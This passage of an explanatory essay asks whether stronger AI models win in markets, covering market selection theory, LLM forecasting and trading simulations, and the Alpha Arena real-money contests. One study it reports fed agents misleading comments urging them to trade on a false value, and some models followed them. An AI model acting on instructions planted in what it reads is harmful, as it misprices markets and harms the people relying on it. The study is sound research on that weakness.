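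Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a similar argument about training. They expect diminishing returns to computing power to bring cheaper models close to the best ones, eventually leaving little advantage even to companies whose computing power grows much faster. That may happen too late to help a firm whose customers have already moved to a popular rival.

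A rich firm could also buy more agents instead of better ones. Chiu and colleagues' results with random agents suggest that this matters most where customers follow ratings and one seller can serve everybody. In Market-Bench, extra copies would still bid for the same 1,000 units.

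## Trading financial assets

A trader in shares or currencies can reinvest nearly all of its profit, so a small lead can grow more in financial markets than in a shop. Economists' *market selection* argument, which long predates language models, holds that money flows from traders with worse beliefs to traders with better ones, until the better ones own nearly everything and set the price.

### Two traders and a coin

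Blume and Easley (2006) illustrate the argument in *The Market Organism* with a market on an event that has two possible outcomes. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Before each toss, traders can buy heads tickets, which pay $1 if the coin lands heads, and tails tickets, which pay $1 if it lands tails. Trader A correctly believes the chance of heads is 60%, while trader B believes it is 50%. Each starts with $100 and bets all of its money on every toss, divided in proportion to its beliefs. On the first toss, A puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and B puts $50 on each.

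Of the $200 bet, $110 is on heads, so a heads ticket costs 55 cents. If the coin lands heads, A ends up with $109.09 and B with $90.91, so A has 1.2 times as much as B. If it lands tails, A has 0.8 times as much. These numbers are the ratios of the two traders' beliefs (60/50 and 40/50), so every toss multiplies A's money relative to B's by 1.2 or 0.8, whatever the price. Because heads comes up six times in ten, A's money relative to B's typically grows by about 2% per toss (1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 = 1.020) and doubles about every 34 tosses.

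The ticket price is the average of the two traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each has. As A gets richer, the price moves towards 60 cents. The table shows what happens with typical luck.

| Tosses so far | A's money per $1 of B's | Price of a heads ticket | A's average profit on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | 55.0 cents | $1.01 |
| 34 | $2 | 56.7 cents | $0.60 |
| 69 | $4 | 58.0 cents | $0.26 |
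| 103 | $8 | 58.9 cents | $0.09 |

The ratio of A's money to B's keeps doubling, but A's profit nearly disappears. By the last row, B has only $22 left, and A pays 58.9 cents for tickets worth 60 cents. A can win at most the $100 that B started with, so to keep earning it would have to find new opponents who are wrong about the coin.

Luck also matters for a long time. After 34 tosses, A is still behind B in about a quarter of cases.

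### When the better forecaster wins

*Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) and *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) establish the general result that if at least one trader has correct beliefs, only traders with correct beliefs keep any wealth in the long run. The result requires *complete* markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome. The economy's total resources must also stay within fixed limits, and all traders must be equally patient. Under these conditions, a trader's attitude to risk does not affect whether it keeps any wealth in the long run.

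Patience matters because traders spend some of their money. Suppose A spends 5% of its money after each toss and B spends 2%. A's better forecast earns it only about 2% per toss, less than the 3-point difference in spending, so B ends up with nearly all the money despite being wrong about the coin. A would also lose in the long run if it paid usage fees of 3% of its money per toss for a stronger model and B paid nothing.

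The argument can also fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a case in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. At that price, realistic traders spend more now and save less, so their share of the wealth shrinks.

Even when the theorem applies, the market ends up only as accurate as its best trader. If A believed 55% instead of 60%, it would still beat B, and the price would settle at 55 cents for a ticket worth 60. A stronger model could therefore win all the money with inaccurate estimates, as long as its rivals' estimates were worse.

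### Why some reward for information must remain

The coin example assumes that A got its better forecast for free. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) considers what happens when good information costs money. If prices reflected everything that informed traders know, anyone could learn it from the price, and nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information, and a trader who paid for research could profit.

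Prices therefore have to stay slightly wrong, by enough for informed traders to earn back what they spent on information. This works only if something else also moves the price, such as random changes in how many shares are for sale. Otherwise uninformed traders could work out from the price exactly what informed traders know.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the advantage of being informed falls as more traders become informed, because prices reveal more of the information and each informed trader has fewer uninformed traders to trade with. In the coin market, if A's forecast cost 10 cents per toss, the forecast would no longer be worth buying once the market price reached about 59 cents.

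The same logic should apply to stronger and weaker models. Some reward for using a better model should last, because better forecasts cost money. But cheaper information makes prices more accurate in this economic model, so the reward should shrink as good models get cheaper. Blume and Easley cite a 2005 study by Sciubba, who found that uninformed traders survive when informed traders have to pay for their information.

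### Forecasting what other models will forecast

Share prices depend partly on what traders expect them to be, unlike the coin, which A and B's beliefs cannot change. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in a market of this kind, copying a 2008 experiment with human participants.

Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays a dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its *fundamental value*, which is what its future dividends are worth today, is 3/0.05 = 60. The agents know both numbers, so they can calculate this. But the software sets the price by taking the average forecast for the next period, adding 3 and dividing by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. A shared forecast therefore produces a price close to it. No forecast can exceed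 1,000.

An agent earns up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if the forecast is off by more than 7. The agent does not buy or sell anything.

Saxena and colleagues first ran each of 15 models in a homogeneous market, with copies of itself. The price stayed at or very near 60 with GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Five other models produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Four did so in every run, and Qwen3-32B in 40% of runs. The other seven models produced neither bubbles nor accurate forecasts.

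The weakest models did not produce bubbles, because a bubble requires agents that can spot a trend and extrapolate it aggressively. The most capable models mostly worked out the fundamental value. Bubbles came mainly from models of intermediate capability, although OpenAI's o3 also produced them in every run. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles in every run with reasoning on and in none with it off.

About half of the 50 runs of a market that mixed six different models had a bubble, although only two of the models produced bubbles on their own. Some bubbles came after a long calm period. Every run used the same models and instructions, so chance differences in the models' answers were enough to determine whether the price rose to several times the asset's value.

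### Who earned more among trend-followers

Saxena and colleagues then put one stronger model, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini, in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, which follow trends. Both stronger models began by forecasting 60, the asset's value, and did badly. If five agents forecast 1,000 and one forecasts 60, the price is 806, and the agent that forecast 60 earns nothing. Both models adapted by following the trend too.

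Gemini earned 535.5 points per period, 38% more than the Qwen agents in its market, which averaged 387.9. It reasoned about what the other agents would forecast and based its own forecast on that. GPT-5 Mini was slower to stop relying on the fundamental value, and combined it with predictions of the others' forecasts before switching fully to the latter. It earned 320.1 points, 21% less than the Qwen agents in its market.

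Gemini also made the market less stable. With Gemini as the sixth agent, bubbles took 6.1 periods to reach their peak and 5.9 to lose half their height, compared with 6.6 and 8.6 in a market of six Qwen agents. With GPT-5 Mini instead, each phase took 9.2 periods.

The experiment's scoring rule awarded points for accuracy, so Gemini's gain did not have to come from the other agents. The Qwen agents earned 4% less alongside Gemini than alongside GPT-5 Mini, a small loss compared with Gemini's lead. In a real market, an agent that could predict a crash would sell to the others just before it, leaving them with the loss.

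Gemini's lead may also be partly due to information about the experiment in its training data. It sometimes mentioned the formula that sets the price, which nobody had given it, and it could identify the original experiment from the instructions. Recognising the experiment was not enough to earn more, though, since GPT-5 Mini could also identify it when asked and still earned less than its weaker rivals.

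The market selection argument concerns forecasts of events that traders can't influence, so this result does not contradict it. When the price depends on other traders' forecasts, an agent can lose by being right too early, and predicting its rivals is a separate skill from forecasting outside events.

### How a trader's own orders limit its profit

Even a trader that knows exactly what a share is worth can't buy as many as it likes at today's price, because its own orders push the price up. This effect is called *price impact*. Suppose a share costs $100, a trader knows it is worth $120, and every 100 shares it buys raise the price by $1. After the trader buys 2,000 shares, the price reaches $120 and buying more would bring no profit. The trader has paid an average of $110 per share, or $220,000 in total, for shares worth $240,000, so it has made $20,000.

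In a *thin* market, where orders move the price more, the profit is smaller. If every 100 shares bought raises the price by $4, the trader can buy only 500 shares before the price reaches $120, and makes a $5,000 profit.

Having more money does not help in either market. In the first market, a trader with $10 million makes the same $20,000 as one with $220,000. Price impact therefore limits how far a trader can compound its profits in any one asset. A second trader with an equally good forecast would compete for the same $20,000.

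*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with price impact. In each round, the price changes by the average net order per agent times a constant that is high in a thin market and low in a deep one. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and falls to 90 after two thirds. Some traders buy and sell at random, and the rest are copies of one language model that can see an estimate of the true value.

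For all three models tested, the price was closer to the true value when the share of language-model traders was higher. With no random traders left, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reverse of the models' order on general benchmarks. Gemini corrected the price best because it traded most aggressively, ordering about 1.5 units for every point of mispricing, compared with about 1.15 for Sonnet.

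These results fit Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that informed traders use up their own opportunities. A model has larger pricing errors to profit from when it trades among random traders than when it trades among copies of itself. However, each market used only one language model, and the results measure prices rather than profits, so they don't show whether Sonnet or Gemini would make more money trading against the other.

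### When capable models make the same mistake

Ross, So and colleagues also found that more capable models trade more alike. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios and removed the part of each order that responded to mispricing. What remained was more similar between capable models than between weaker ones, whether or not they came from the same company. In this test, adding more models could therefore remove only about half the variance of a single model's errors.

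Similar errors become dangerous when the models share bad information. In another version of the market, every agent read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with only random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's.

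The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily the models follow instructions in the text they read. Still, an agent that ignored the comments could have bought the asset cheaply from all the others. In a market of similar models, thinking differently may help an agent more than doing the same analysis slightly better.

### Alpha Arena: models trading real money

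The best-known contest with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the American AI research lab Nof1. According to the Chinese news article *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (Sina, 2026), six models each got $10,000 in October 2025 to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days. They all had the same instructions and price data, with no news. They could borrow to make bets of up to 20 times their own money, and at that limit a 5% move in the wrong direction would lose all the money they had put in.

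In the contest, Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lost between 31% and 63%, and GPT-5 lost the most, $6,266. Qwen made 43 trades, while Gemini made 238 and paid fees on each. The models traded with everyone else on the exchange, so GPT-5's loss did not go to Qwen, and the results don't measure how much one model can take from another.

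Nof1's second contest, Season 1.5, began in November 2025 and used tokens that track American technology shares. Eight models each played four parallel contests with $10,000 in each, for 32 results and $320,000 in total. One contest imposed defensive rules, another allowed high leverage, and another showed the models their rivals' standings. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of the money.

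Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the contest where it could see its rivals and 12.1% across all four contests. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Grok made money in every contest. If so, only two of the other 28 results were profits. Grok's four profits are weaker evidence of skill than they appear, because the contests covered the same shares over the same two weeks, and one good guess about the market could have produced all four.

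The models' trading habits also changed between contests. Qwen, which had traded rarely in the first one, made 1,418 trades in the contest that Grok won with 158 trades. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* (2025), Nof1's post about the first contest, reports that small changes to the prompt changed how the models behaved.

By late November 2026, Season 2 had not started. Nof1 plans to make it longer and to give the models web search and more time to reason. The models in the first two contests are several generations old, so their losses are weak evidence of how current models would trade.

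### Why a few weeks cannot rank traders

Halfway through the first contest, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Magnus Ross (2025) simulated a program that traded the same assets at random with similar leverage. It did as well as the leading model about 10% of the time, so with six models competing, it would not be surprising for one to be that lucky. The market then turned, and most of the gains were gone within about a week.

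Investors often measure skill with the *Sharpe ratio*, the yearly return above what a safe deposit pays, divided by how much returns typically vary from year to year. Suppose an agent has a true ratio of 1, with an expected gain of 20% per year and a standard deviation of 20 points. The expected gain grows in proportion to time, but the variation grows only with the square root of time, because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

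| Length of contest | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Gain divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 0.9% | 4.3 points | 0.2 |
| 1 year | 20% | 20 points | 1 |
| 4 years | 80% | 40 points | 2 |

Researchers usually want a result to be about two standard deviations from zero before they stop attributing it to luck, and this agent would need four years to reach that threshold. In a 17-day contest it would lose money about 41% of the time, despite its real skill. To reach the threshold in 17 days, it would need a ratio above 9. The table ignores compounding.

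Ranking two skilled traders takes even longer. If one has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and the other 0.5, and their results are independent and equally variable, it takes about 32 years to tell which is better. It takes less time if they hold similar investments, because the same market swings affect both. Either way, new models replace old ones long before the comparison is finished.

Evidence of a trader's skill depends more on the number of independent bets than on the time spent trading. In the coin market, A's lead over B would pass the same test after about 390 tosses, or less than seven hours at one toss per minute. A trader that can find thousands of small, unrelated bets per year will have a higher Sharpe ratio and can show its skill sooner. Alpha Arena's models mostly made large bets on a few assets that tend to rise and fall together.

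Researchers can't easily get around the problem by testing models on old prices either. A model trained in 2026 has the March 2020 market crash in its training data. Simulations avoid this, and researchers can repeat them many times, but the other traders are simulated too.

Many contests give somewhat better evidence than one. ThinkAdvisor reports that Flat Circle, a blog about AI and investing, tracked 11 such contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. The models could improve with better research and faster trading, and Jim Moran, who writes the blog, expects the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund.

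Public contests may also miss the agents that succeed. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge. He expects owners to keep quiet about such strategies once they start to work. Secrecy would make sense, since each rival that copied a strategy would reduce the profits from it.
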